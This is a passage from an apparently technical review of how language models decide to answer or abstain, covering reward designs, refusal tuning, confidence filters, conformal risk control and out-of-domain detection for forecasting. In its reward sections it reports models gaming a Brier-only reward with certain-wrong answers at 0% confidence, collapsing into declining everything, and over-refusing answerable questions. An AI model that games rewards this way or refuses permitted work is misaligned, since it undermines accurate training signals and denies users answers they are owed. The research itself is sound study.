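In the second row, removing the commitment-promoting components made the models answer more, the opposite of what the label suggests. This happened because components are labelled by how their effects differ between answerable and unanswerable questions, not by the direction in which they push. A component counts as abstention-promoting if it raises $\Delta$ more on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, even if it pushes towards answering on both. Removing the commitment-promoting components mostly made the models worse at telling the two kinds of question apart, lowering the AUROC by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.07 when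 random components were removed.

The first row depends heavily on two models, Llama 3B and Phi-4 mini. In the other eight models, removing the abstention-promoting components changed about 9% of replies in each direction.

Nguyen and colleagues also made each group's output three times as strong:

| Components strengthened | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
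| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Abstention-promoting | 19.7% | 41.5% |
| Commitment-promoting | 41.8% | 21.0% |

The changes went in the expected directions, so the components do affect the decision. But whenever one type of error fell, the other rose by a similar amount. Strengthening the components changed how often the models answered without making them better at deciding when to answer.

The best evidence that the models fail to use information they have comes from a small classifier given the circuit's contributions to $\Delta$. It made the right decision 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the sign of $\Delta$. A similar classifier given random components from outside the circuit was right only about 69% of the time. On two datasets not used for training, the circuit classifier's advantage over the sign of $\Delta$ shrank to 6.9 points, so the classifier had probably learned, in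 part, what unanswerable questions look like in particular datasets.

Some of the labels are also debatable. One question labelled "unanswerable" is whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. Llama 3B answered yes, which seems reasonable but counts as an error. The questions about future events have the same problem as those in AbstentionBench, because only abstaining counts as correct.

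### Which explanation fits best

The incentive argument and the circuits can both be right. Incentives might explain why training produces a model that answers too readily, while circuits describe how the model does it. A simpler possibility is that the model is often unsure whether anything is missing. These explanations predict different things:

| Explanation | An observation that would favour it |
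|---|---|
| Scoring rewards guessing | Copies of one model, trained under different scoring rules, notice gaps equally often but decline at different rates |
| Next-word prediction starts the guessing | The model already answers too readily before any training on rewards |
| Familiar names switch off declining | With equally little information, the model answers more often about famous subjects than obscure ones |
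| The push to answer comes before the correction | Strengthening the later components reduces unsupported answers without causing more needless refusals |
| The model is unsure that anything is missing | It declines when it is nearly certain of a gap and answers when it has only a slight suspicion |

For factual questions, the best-supported explanation is that models have learned a tendency to answer, which instructions and rewards can change. Gu and colleagues' check-first instruction and the SimpleQA results both support this. Uncertainty about whether anything is missing probably explains much of the rest, since the models in Gu and colleagues' study often noticed no gap. The commit–abstain circuit is weaker evidence about causes, because strengthening its later components mostly replaced one kind of error with another. In the feeling-of-knowing study, models did not reliably reason longer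 when their ratings were low, which also suggests weak control but doesn't identify the cause.

None of these studies measured the gap on forecasts. A direct test would give a model the same forecasting questions with and without the relevant news articles, then check whether it notices when they are missing and whether its probability moves towards the base rate. The model might write that it has no information about the mine but still give a probability near 85%. If right-or-wrong rewards caused this, training the model on the Brier score should fix it. If the model still gave probabilities near 85% for famous companies but not for obscure ones, familiar names would be the more likely cause.

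## Training a model to abstain, or filtering its answers

Developers can train a model to write "I don't know", or they can let it answer every question and use a separate filter to withhold the answers most likely to be wrong. Training could change the model's tendency to answer, which instructions only suppress. A filter doesn't change that tendency, but developers can make the filter stricter or looser without retraining the model.

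Nearly all the evidence for both comes from factual questions and maths problems, so it applies better to open-ended forecasts than to yes-or-no ones.

### Refusal tuning

*R-Tuning* (2023) describes an early method for training a model to express uncertainty. Developers ask the model questions with known answers and note which questions it gets wrong. They then train it on examples that express uncertainty on those questions and answer the others normally. In the main version, the model learns to give an answer and express its uncertainty about it. In another version, the examples replace the answer with a refusal such as "I do not know the answer". The method's developers tested it on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones were generally better at refusing.

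Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* that the labels used to train a model to abstain take a lot of resources to collect and apply only to the version of the model that answered the questions. If the model later learns an answer, its training examples still mark that question as one to refuse.

Training a model to refuse every question it got wrong works less well for forecasts. A wrong answer about a past event, such as when the first pit opened, usually means that the model doesn't know. But a good forecaster's 80% forecasts fail one time in five, so this training would partly teach the model to refuse questions it had forecast well.

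### Rewards for right, wrong and declined answers

Reinforcement learning doesn't need these labels, because the reward depends on the outcome of each new attempt. TruthRL, one of the methods that Zhang and colleagues tested, gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. Other methods give 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a value $a$ between 0 and 1 for declining. The model should then answer when its chance of being right, $s$, is above $a$, which is the earlier penalty rule on a different scale. TruthRL's rewards are equivalent to $a = 0.5$.

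A third kind of reward asks for a confidence as well as an answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combined credit for right answers with a Brier penalty on the stated confidence $c$. If $r$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is:

$$r - (c-r)^2$$

For any answer, the average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence $c$ equals the answer's true chance of being right, $s$. The average reward is then $s - s(1-s) = s^2$, which increases with $s$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

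Suppose a model's best guess about the chief executive on 30 June has a 30% chance of being right. These are the average rewards for three possible responses:

| Reward | Best guess, 90% confident | Best guess, 30% confident | "Unknown", 0% confident | Favoured response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if right, otherwise 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | Guess, with any confidence |
| 1 if right, 0.5 for declining, 0 if wrong | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 | Decline |
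| Brier penalty alone | −0.57 | −0.21 | 0 | "Unknown" |
| Credit for a right answer, with Brier penalty | −0.27 | 0.09 | 0 | Guess, 30% confident |
| Double credit for a right answer, with Brier penalty | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0 | Guess, 30% confident |

The third row shows why the Brier penalty can't be used alone here. A model can avoid any penalty by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. This happens in practice. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), a model trained on the Brier score alone got only 0.6% of answers right, while one that also received credit for right answers got 66%. (A yes-or-no forecast doesn't have this loophole, because the model can't choose an event that is certain not to happen.)

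Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions from HotPotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked evidence:

| Training | Accuracy on HotPotQA | Calibration error on HotPotQA | Calibration error on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
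| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, then a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Reward with a Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The Brier penalty greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. On datasets other than HotPotQA, the calibration error was about half that of the untrained model but seven times as large as on HotPotQA. A developer who set a confidence threshold using HotPotQA would therefore get many more wrong answers than expected on other datasets. The separate classifier, a kind of filter, did nearly as well as the Brier penalty but requires running a second large model.

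A model trained this way doesn't decline to answer unless someone adds a threshold. This is an advantage for open-ended forecasts, because the reader can still see a 30% guess and decide whether it is useful.

### Models that learn to decline everything

Rewarding a model for declining to answer can stop it from learning to solve more problems. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and declining earns 0.4. If the model can solve only 20% of problems, its average reward for trying is 0.2, half the reward for declining, so training moves it towards declining. Soon it almost never tries, and it can't improve without attempts.

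*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports this collapse in a small network in a maze, where it could try for the goal or go to a safe square nearby. With a reward of 0.1 for the safe square, the network almost never went there. With 0.2, it kept some ability to reach the goal but soon stopped improving. With 0.3 or more, it went to the safe square every time.

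Their alternative, GracefulRL, replaces the average reward with logarithms of two probabilities:

$$(1-a)\log P(\text{right}) + a\log\bigl(1 - P(\text{wrong})\bigr)$$

The first term falls without limit as the chance of a right answer approaches zero, so training still strongly pushes a model that declines nearly everything to attempt answers.

They trained two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on maths problems at five values of $a$: 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. They paired each value with its own instruction, from always attempting an answer to "Be quite careful and avoid guessing". After training, a user can change how cautious the model is by changing the instruction. On problems from AIME, a difficult maths competition, the larger model's share of wrong answers fell from 79.1% at the least cautious setting to 8.9% at the most cautious, while its share of right answers fell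 by only 3.1 percentage points.

That is a large improvement, but the model was still less cautious than its reward warranted. It solved at most 20.9% of the problems at the boldest setting, and so at most 17.8% at the most cautious one. At most two-thirds of its answers at the most cautious setting were therefore right, but with a reward of 0.8 for declining, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 80%. Under the simple three-outcome reward, the model would have scored higher by declining every problem.

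The logarithms may be part of the reason. If the model solves a problem in a fraction $s$ of its attempts and $s$ is below $a$, the formula is highest when the model attempts the problem with frequency $(1-a)/(1-s)$. With $s = 0.1$ and $a = 0.8$, the model would attempt it 22% of the time, whereas the simple reward is highest if it never does. The method therefore allows some bad guesses to keep training stable.

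In Minesweeper, caution also helped the model win. With $a = 0.5$, it cleared the board in 77.4% of games and hit a mine in 6.0%, compared with 67.4% and 17.0% without a reward for safe play. The maths training carried over to other subjects. On AbstentionBench, the 4-billion-parameter model's F1 score rose from 0.472 at $a = 0.2$ to 0.677 at $a = 0.8$, while an ordinary Qwen3 assistant of the same size scored 0.590. F1 combines the share of abstentions that were correct with the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained.

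### Training models to judge their reasoning

In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a model to compare two attempts at the same maths problem and identify the more trustworthy one, a less direct approach than training it to refuse. Three Qwen3 models of different sizes produced the attempts. A much larger model judged each pair eight times, and the researchers kept only pairs on which at least five judgments agreed. Some pairs combined a smaller model's right answer with a larger model's wrong one, so that the model being trained couldn't rely on always choosing the larger model's answer.

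The model was trained on about 70,000 comparisons, then given ordinary maths training and reinforcement learning. At 14 billion parameters, it averaged 69.4% on maths and had an F1 of 66.4 (out of 100) on AbstentionBench, compared with 67.2% and 60.8 for a model given only the ordinary training. But the ordinary model had been trained on much less data. When Li and colleagues gave it a similar number of extra maths examples, its abstention score rose to 64.4. At 4 billion parameters, the model given extra maths examples scored 67.0 on abstention, and the one trained on comparisons scored 64.5. So the comparisons probably help larger models a little, but a good part of the 5.6-point gain at 14 billion parameters may come from having more data.

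In the same study, the researchers trained another model to refuse directly, using about 23,000 unanswerable problems that ended in a refusal, mixed with 57,000 answerable ones. It got higher abstention scores than the model trained on comparisons, but it also refused many questions it should have answered, which is called over-refusal. At 14 billion parameters, its accuracy on answerable questions was 76.7%, compared with 85.2% for the comparison-trained model. When the instructions mentioned abstaining, the figures were 68.1% and 84.0%. Over-refusal can go unnoticed if researchers report an abstention score without separately measuring accuracy on answerable questions.

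Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, found that models often identify missing information in the first quarter of their reasoning, then continue anyway. They added a penalty for reasoning beyond that point. If a response has $n$ sentences of reasoning and first mentions missing information in sentence $k$, the reward is:

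$$0.5 + 0.5\,r - 0.5\,\frac{n-k}{n}$$

Here $r$ is 1 for a right answer or a correct abstention. A model that notices the gap in sentence 10 and correctly abstains after 40 sentences earns 0.625. Stopping after 12 sentences would earn 0.917. (A model could also increase its reward by mentioning the gap later, but in most cases the trained models simply stopped sooner.)

Across four models, this training improved abstention by 14.7% on average and made the reasoning 44% shorter, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by about three percentage points. The models also became much better at abstaining when the reward covered only right answers and correct abstentions, so the penalty seems to save time more than it improves the decision to abstain. It could even harm a forecaster with a search tool, because a forecaster that notices the company's latest filing is missing should often search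 for it.

### Setting a filter with held-out questions

To build a filter, a developer needs a confidence signal and a set of held-out questions, which are settled questions not used in training. The model answers all of them, and the developer compares the confidence scores with the results. If answers scored above 0.7 are right 90% of the time and the application can tolerate a 10% error rate, then 0.7 is a reasonable threshold. The system withholds any later answer with a lower score.

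*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, October 2026) compared this approach with abstention training on the same model, Qwen3-14B, using factual questions from the quiz dataset TriviaQA. For a required confidence $t$, a right answer earns $1-t$, a wrong one loses $t$, and declining scores 0.

They trained the model with this reward in four different ways, three times each, at thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90%. One filter used the original model's own estimate that its answer was true, corrected with 500 held-out questions. The other was a learned selector, a copy of the model with a small add-on, trained on 8,000 of the model's answers to predict which were right. They then tested every system at two new thresholds, 65% and 85%. They also tried questions from a different dataset, NQ-Open, without adjusting anything:

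| System | TriviaQA: score | Answered | Wrong when answered | NQ-Open: score | Answered | Wrong when answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | −0.141 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.279 | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| Best of the four kinds of abstention training | +0.009 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −0.023 | 10.0% | 48.5% |
| Filter on the model's own estimate | +0.024 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −0.031 | 10.7% | 63.6% |
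| Learned selector | +0.042 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −0.012 | 9.5% | 43.0% |
| Always decline | 0 | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than the simpler filter and got fewer of them wrong. When the required confidence threshold rose from 65% to 85%, the share of questions the selector answered fell from about 41% to 21%. The best trained model's share fell by only two percentage points, and the share fell by about as much for a version whose reward ignored the stated threshold.

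On NQ-Open, every system scored worse than it would have by declining every question. This was partly because the automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong when their wording differed from the reference. After the researchers corrected a sample of the grades, the selector's score rose to −0.004, which is too close to zero to tell whether it was better or worse than always declining.

The comparison somewhat favours the selector, which learned from 2,000 questions, while the abstention training used only 504. The abstention training was also much slower, taking nearly 24 hours for 12 runs, compared with under two hours for three selector runs. Results varied too much between runs to show reliable differences among the four kinds of training. A weakness in the reward may contribute. Training compares several responses to the same question, and if all of them are answers rather than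 abstentions, a higher threshold lowers every reward by the same amount, so the model gets no signal to be more careful.

### What abstention training adds to a filter

Terven and colleagues changed the answers in one approach and only the selection in the other, so we can't tell from their results whether an improvement comes from better answers or better selection. Zhang and colleagues separated these effects. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 wrong. A filter withholds 30 answers, of which 25 are wrong, leaving 15 errors among 70 answers, or 21%. If abstention training withholds equally well but also corrects four of the remaining errors, the error rate falls to 11 in 70, or 16%, and the difference between the two systems comes entirely from better answers.

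This is close to the result for TruthRL on three models and three sets of factual questions. About 84% of the questions TruthRL declined were ones the original model had got wrong. The figure was about 85% for a filter based on semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning. TruthRL's remaining advantage over the filter came from better answers.

They therefore trained each model only to answer correctly and then added a filter. The table gives average error rates, with each filter adjusted to answer as many questions as the trained model in its row. The filters are probes that read the model's internal activations. UCPO is another reinforcement-learning method, whose rewards change during training:

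| Abstention training | Error rate after training | Filter on the original model | Filter after accuracy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

Filtering the original model's answers was enough to beat R-Tuning and UCPO. Compared with three versions of TruthRL, accuracy training plus a filter had a lower error rate in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its error rate was 1.5 points lower on average. That average advantage came entirely from Qwen3-8B, the only reasoning model, where it was about 5 points. TruthRL was slightly better on the other two models. These results suggest that a good filter matches the best abstention training on factual questions and clearly beats the weaker kinds.

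The filter is also easier to adjust. The three versions of TruthRL gave the model a reward of −0.5, 0 or 0.5 for declining to answer, which should make it answer when it is at least 25%, 50% or 75% sure, respectively. Yet the share of questions answered varied by less than five percentage points across the three versions in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset.

Arora and colleagues' result on maths favours training. They found that a model trained with GracefulRL gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than a model trained with Damani's reward and then filtered with a threshold on its stated confidence. But they didn't test filtering with a probe, and their comparison didn't separate better answering from better abstention. Neither study tested the other's method, so it isn't clear whether the results differ because of the task, the filter or the training.

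Training a model for accuracy can damage the signals that a filter uses. In the Llama model, signals such as semantic entropy became much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones after training. The probe held up better because the researchers refitted it after training. A developer who updates a forecasting model should likewise refit its filter before using it.

### A limit on the error rate

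A threshold that gave 10% errors on held-out questions may just have been lucky. Conformal risk control adds a safety margin. The developer chooses an error limit, such as 10%, and an acceptable chance of exceeding it, such as 5%. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) describe one version in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*. For each possible threshold, the developer counts the held-out answers that would pass, $n$, and the errors among them, $k$. The upper bound on the error rate, $U$, solves:

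$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}\, U^i (1-U)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

If the true error rate were $U$, $k$ or fewer errors would occur only 5% of the time. The developer uses the most permissive threshold for which $U$ is at most 10%. If 200 answers pass and 10 are wrong, the observed error rate is 5% and $U$ is about 8%, so the threshold is acceptable. If 14 are wrong, the observed rate is 7%, but $U$ is above 10%, so the threshold is not acceptable. Even with no errors, at least 29 answers must pass before $U$ falls below 10%.

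The guarantee holds even if the model's confidence is poorly calibrated, because a poor signal just makes the system decline more often. But the new questions must be exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that if someone shuffled the two sets together, they would have no way to tell which questions were new.

Salem and colleagues tested the method on 1,172 multiple-choice science questions. They split the questions at random into held-out and test halves 500 times, which satisfies the assumption. With one threshold for all questions, the system still exceeded the 10% limit in 9% to 11% of trials, about twice the intended 5%. This may be because the procedure tries 100 thresholds and keeps the most permissive one that passes, which gives a bad threshold many chances to pass by luck. Random variation in the test half probably adds to it. Salem and colleagues blame a loose bound from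 too few held-out questions, but that is less likely because a loose bound should make the system more cautious.

When they then violated the assumption by raising the share of hard questions from a third to a half, the system exceeded the limit in 47% of trials for Qwen3-4B, 32% for Llama 3.1 8B and 15% for Gemma 3 4B.

Group-conditional versions set a separate threshold for each kind of question. When easy, medium and hard questions each had their own, the figures fell to 0%, 0% and 11%. Separate thresholds make a change in the mix of questions matter much less. Salem and colleagues' full method also arranges the groups in levels, such as all questions, then topics, then difficulty within a topic. If a question doesn't pass the threshold for its narrowest group, the system tries the broader ones. The method divides the 5% among the groups so that the guarantee holds for all of them at once.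 With five groups, each gets 1%.

The extra protection greatly reduces how often the system answers. For Qwen, the share of questions answered fell from 85% with a single threshold to 48% with the full method. For Gemma, it fell from 29% to 8%.

### Why forecasts strain the guarantee

Group-conditional methods protect against a new mix of familiar kinds of question, but not against a change within one kind. For example, a developer filtering forecasts about mining projects has to set the threshold on old projects and apply it to new ones. If most of the old projects date from years when copper was expensive and the price then collapses, companies will delay many new pits at the same time, and forecasts that were 90% reliable may become much less so. A separate threshold for mining wouldn't prevent this, because the change is within that group.

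Outcomes also depend on each other. If one fall in the copper price delayed 40 of the 200 projects in the held-out set, those 40 outcomes are closer to one piece of evidence than to 40. The formula for $U$ treats them as independent, so the bound is less reliable than it appears.

Using only recent questions creates a different problem. If a set of questions asks whether various pits will open by December, nearly all those settled by June will have resolved yes, because a question settles as soon as its pit opens, while the rest must wait for the deadline. A threshold based on those early results would be badly biased. The developer should wait until the whole set has settled, but the model may have been replaced by then.

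The guarantee can also fail when the model or its instructions change. In Salem and colleagues' tests, asking Qwen to reason step by step raised the error rate from 7.3% to 20.3% when the threshold stayed the same. Setting a new threshold lowered it to 6.7%, but the system then answered only 36% of questions. Using a threshold from one set of general-knowledge questions on another also failed, because the system answered none of the questions in the second set.

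For yes-or-no forecasts, the developer must also decide what counts as an error. A limit on the average Brier score would discard uncertain questions on which the model is better than the market. Limiting how much worse the model does than the fallback would make more sense. That difference can range from −1 to 1, so the developer would need to replace the bound above, which applies to counts of right and wrong answers, with one for averages.

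### Tests on real forecasts

Few studies have applied these methods to real forecasting questions. Those by Arora, Terven, Zhang, Li, Tsvilodub, Salem and their colleagues did not. The most useful study that did is *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* by Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), who used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into 52,000 questions with short answers, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by a certain date. They then trained Qwen3-8B on these questions with three different rewards.

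Rewarding only right answers made the model's stated confidence so poor that it scored worse than if it had stated 0% every time. The second reward, labelled "only Brier score", is the same as Damani's, which combines credit for a right answer with a Brier penalty. The model trained on it wrote "Unknown", with almost no confidence, in about 40% of its responses. The third reward gave double credit for right answers, as in the last row of the reward table. It reduced the share of "Unknown" responses to about 4% and produced more right answers, with no loss on the Brier measure.

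The table of rewards helps to explain the change. Both rewards favour an honest guess over "Unknown", but double credit favours it more. If the best guess has a 10% chance of being right, an honest guess earns only $0.1^2 = 0.01$ on average under Damani's reward, so the model has little to learn from. With double credit, the same guess earns $0.1 + 0.1^2 = 0.11$.

Whether 40% is too much depends on the reader. Someone who wants a single name may prefer "Unknown" to a guess that is wrong nine times out of ten, but someone comparing possible prime ministers would lose useful information, since a 10% chance may be high when there are dozens of candidates. To reduce made-up answers, Chandak and colleagues suggest instead letting the model guess and then replacing answers below 10% confidence with "I do not know". A reader or developer could then choose a different cut-off.

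Training on outcomes can also distort a model's probabilities without making it refuse any questions. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that such training has improved Brier scores by 5% to 10%, but that enough rounds of it can push forecasts towards 0% or 100%. The Brier score doesn't normally reward exaggeration, but a model that sees the same settled question many times can memorise the outcome, and it then scores best by forecasting that outcome with complete certainty. Stopping the training early can prevent this.

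*AlphaBet* (2026) trains forecasting agents using the Brier score of their forecasts on several dates before each question settles, plus a penalty for badly formatted responses. It proves that the formatting penalty doesn't change which forecasts are best. The reward improves the agents' probabilities but gives no separate credit for declining to forecast.

A reward for declining a yes-or-no forecast should depend on the fallback, unlike GracefulRL's fixed reward. If $p$ is the model's forecast, $m$ the fallback's and $y$ the outcome, it could be:

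$$\text{Reward} = \begin{cases} -(p-y)^2 & \text{if the model forecasts} \\ -(m-y)^2 & \text{if it defers} \end{cases}$$

On average, the difference between the two rewards equals the gain over the fallback, so forecasting would bring the model a higher reward only when that gain is positive. The model would need many settled questions to learn this, because a single outcome is weak evidence of the gain.

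## Detecting questions outside a forecaster's domain

Confidence thresholds and rewards learned from settled questions may fail on new kinds of question. A forecasting system therefore needs to detect such questions, preferably before it does any research.

### What counts as a domain

A forecaster's domain is the range of questions on which someone has measured its accuracy. It has four parts: the topic, the form of the question, the time horizon and the information available to the forecaster. Suppose a developer has tested a model on 2,000 yes-or-no questions about politics and business in Latin America. All of them settled within 90 days, and the model could search the news.

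| Part of the domain | Inside | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Will a copper mine in Chile open next month? | Will a malaria drug pass its trial next month? |
| Form | Will the second pit open next month? | If copper falls by 20%, will the second pit open next month? |
| Time horizon | Will the mine be operating in 60 days? | Will the mine be operating in 2050? |
| Information | The second pit, with recent local news | The second pit, when no newspaper has covered it |

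A combination can be new even if each part is familiar. A model might have a long record on mining questions and on ten-year questions, but none on ten-year questions about mining. The developer should therefore record the number of settled questions and the average gain over the fallback for each combination.

### Unfamiliar questions and hard questions

Some unfamiliar questions are easy to forecast. ForecastBench includes questions such as whether a vaccine for sepsis will exist by next month. A model tested only on elections has no track record on vaccines, but it can safely answer close to 0% because new vaccines rarely appear in any given month.

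Some familiar questions are still hard to forecast. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* presents a search-based system, the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster. The paper reports that every method it compared performed at chance on questions about share prices, a regular subject on ForecastBench. Deferring wouldn't help with these, because no fallback does better. Deferring makes more sense for temperature questions, which are also familiar. The language model struggled with seasonal patterns, so the system sends these questions to a simple statistical model.

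Across the 12 versions of the system and 400 questions in the same paper, the choice of question explained 62% of the variation in scores and the choice of version only 3%. A detector that predicts large errors will therefore mostly find questions that are hard for every version, rather than those on which the model does worse than the fallback.

### Topic classifiers

The simplest detector sorts questions by topic. A language model assigns each settled question to a topic, and the developer records the forecaster's results on each topic. The system assigns new questions to topics the same way and flags any whose topic has too few settled questions or a poor record.

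The system can also flag questions that fit no topic well. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2017) proposed using a classifier's highest class probability to detect them. If a classifier gives a question a 95% chance of being about mining, the system accepts the label. If it gives 35% to mining, 33% to health and 32% to law, the system flags the question.

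A classifier can confidently assign a question to the wrong topic, for example by grouping Bitcoin mining with copper. Accuracy records by topic are also noisy, and Karkar and Chopra's figures for geopolitics and finance came from only 25 questions each. Most importantly, the label "mining" stays the same if the copper price collapses and companies start to delay projects.

### Distance from settled questions

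An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A detector can then measure how far a new question is from the settled ones. If every list $x$ has length 1, the average distance to the $k$ nearest settled questions is:

$$d(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(1 - x\cdot x_i)$$

Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the second pit has the embedding (0.80, 0.60) and a question about a cancer drug has (−0.60, 0.80):

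| Settled question | Embedding | Distance to the second pit | Distance to the cancer drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did a lithium plant open in Argentina? | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.04 | 0.72 |
| Did a copper mine open in Chile? | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.06 | 1.35 |
| Did Peru's central bank raise interest rates? | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Did Peru's ruling party win the election? | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.20 | 1.60 |

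With $k=3$, the question about the second pit scores 0.10 and the one about the cancer drug scores 0.82. To set a threshold, the developer calculates the same score for each settled question, using the other settled questions as its neighbours. These scores range from 0.22 to 0.42, so with a threshold of 0.42 the developer would accept the question about the pit and flag the one about the drug. With thousands of settled questions, the developer might choose a threshold that flags 5% of them.

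The distance depends only on the wording, so the second pit would score 0.10 both before and after a collapse in the copper price. Embeddings may also be similar for questions ending "by June 2027" and "by June 2077", although the deadlines are 50 years apart.

### Distance in the model's activations

A detector can measure distance using the forecasting model's own activations instead of a separate embedding. Lee and colleagues (2018) developed this approach in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. Ren and colleagues (2023) applied it to models that write summaries and translations in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*.

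The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance. The developer runs the model on the settled questions, summarises the activations for each one as a list of numbers $z$, and calculates their average $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The distance of a new question is:

$$D(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}$$

This measures each difference against that feature's normal variation. If one feature has a standard deviation of 2 and another 0.5, a difference of 2 units counts as 1 on the first feature and 4 on the second. The covariance matrix also adjusts for features that tend to rise and fall together.

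Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, tested such detectors on a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B. The reference texts were ordinary messages, and the detectors had to give higher scores to unusual ones, such as spam or hate speech. One detector used the Mahalanobis distance on nine features of the activations. Another, adapted from a method called D²HScore, used the way activations spread out and drift between layers. Saghir calculated the AUROC for all texts and again after matching ordinary and unusual texts by length:

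| Unusual texts | D²HScore, all texts | D²HScore, matched length | Mahalanobis, all texts | Mahalanobis, matched length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.919 | 0.530 | 0.828 | 0.848 |
| Attempts to bypass safety rules | 0.836 | 0.455 | 0.765 | 0.850 |
| Hate speech | 0.551 | 0.514 | 0.379 | 0.395 |
| Toxic chat | 0.678 | 0.504 | 0.419 | 0.420 |

Much of D²HScore's apparent success on spam came from differences in length. Forecasting questions could cause the same problem, because some platforms write long settlement rules and others write a single line.

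The Mahalanobis detector has a different problem. On hate speech and toxic chat, its AUROC was below 0.5, so it tended to rank ordinary texts as more unusual than the unusual ones. The activations did contain useful information, since a simple classifier trained on labelled examples of both kinds had AUROCs of 0.644 and 0.656 on held-out texts. Distance computed from the same features had AUROCs of 0.444 and 0.457.

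This happened because the unusual texts were tightly clustered. A group's average squared distance from $\mu$ is the squared distance of its centre from $\mu$ plus the group's spread around that centre. Suppose the ordinary texts are centred on $\mu$ with a spread of 9, so their average squared distance is 9. If the hate speech has a centre at a squared distance of 1 and a spread of 5, its average is only 6, so its members are closer to $\mu$ on average even though its centre is further away.

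The reversal also occurred on new sets of toxic comments (0.467) and ironic tweets (0.435), and a nearest-neighbour distance also ranked texts backwards on the tweets. Of ten other evaluations, five were above chance and five were inconclusive. A developer should test a distance score on known out-of-domain questions of similar length before relying on it, but such a test can't include examples of changes that haven't happened yet.

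### Disagreement between forecasts

Models' forecasts may differ more on questions outside their domain. A system can measure this difference by averaging the gaps between each pair of forecasts. If three models give 20%, 30% and 70%, the gaps are 10, 40 and 50 points, so the average is about 33 points.

The Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster provides one of the few tests of this idea on real events. It forecasts each question five times, and its developer tried moving the combined forecast towards a market price, a base rate or 50% when the five runs disagreed. The weight on the model's own forecast was:

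$$\alpha = \max(f,\; 1 - c\,s)$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the five forecasts in log-odds, $c$ controls how quickly the weight falls and $f$ is its minimum. Cross-validation gave a weight of 1, which ignores the disagreement. This is evidence against automatically reducing the weight when runs disagree, but it doesn't rule out using disagreement to choose questions for further research.

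One example from the paper shows how that could help. The question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. The five forecasts averaged 57%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. One run gave 28% because the site used fixed map images, which take a long time to update. The site didn't make the change in time. Moving the average from 57% to 50% would have improved the Brier score from 0.32 to 0.25, but accepting the dissenting run's reason and forecasting 28% would have improved it to 0.08.

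As with repeated answers, disagreement among models can't reveal when they all lack the same information, such as news of a collapse in the copper price.

### Too few relevant search results

A system can also flag questions on which its search finds little relevant material. In *FinAbstain*, Torres, Cheng and Huang (2026) proposed measuring retrieval weakness as 1 minus the average relevance of the retrieved documents. If three documents have relevance scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, the average is 0.4 and the retrieval weakness is 0.6. Their system for forecasting share prices would combine this score with disagreement between models, contradictions between documents and other signals, and abstain when the total is too high.

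FinAbstain is only a proposal so far. Torres and colleagues label all of its results as simulated, so those results are not evidence that the method works.

An average can also be misleading. If the document with a relevance of 0.9 is the mining company's latest filing, the forecaster may have everything it needs. Checking for one recent document about the right subject avoids this problem. But that check would still miss a change in a well-known subject, because a search returns many recent, relevant pages whether or not old patterns still hold.

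### Adding a detector to a confidence filter

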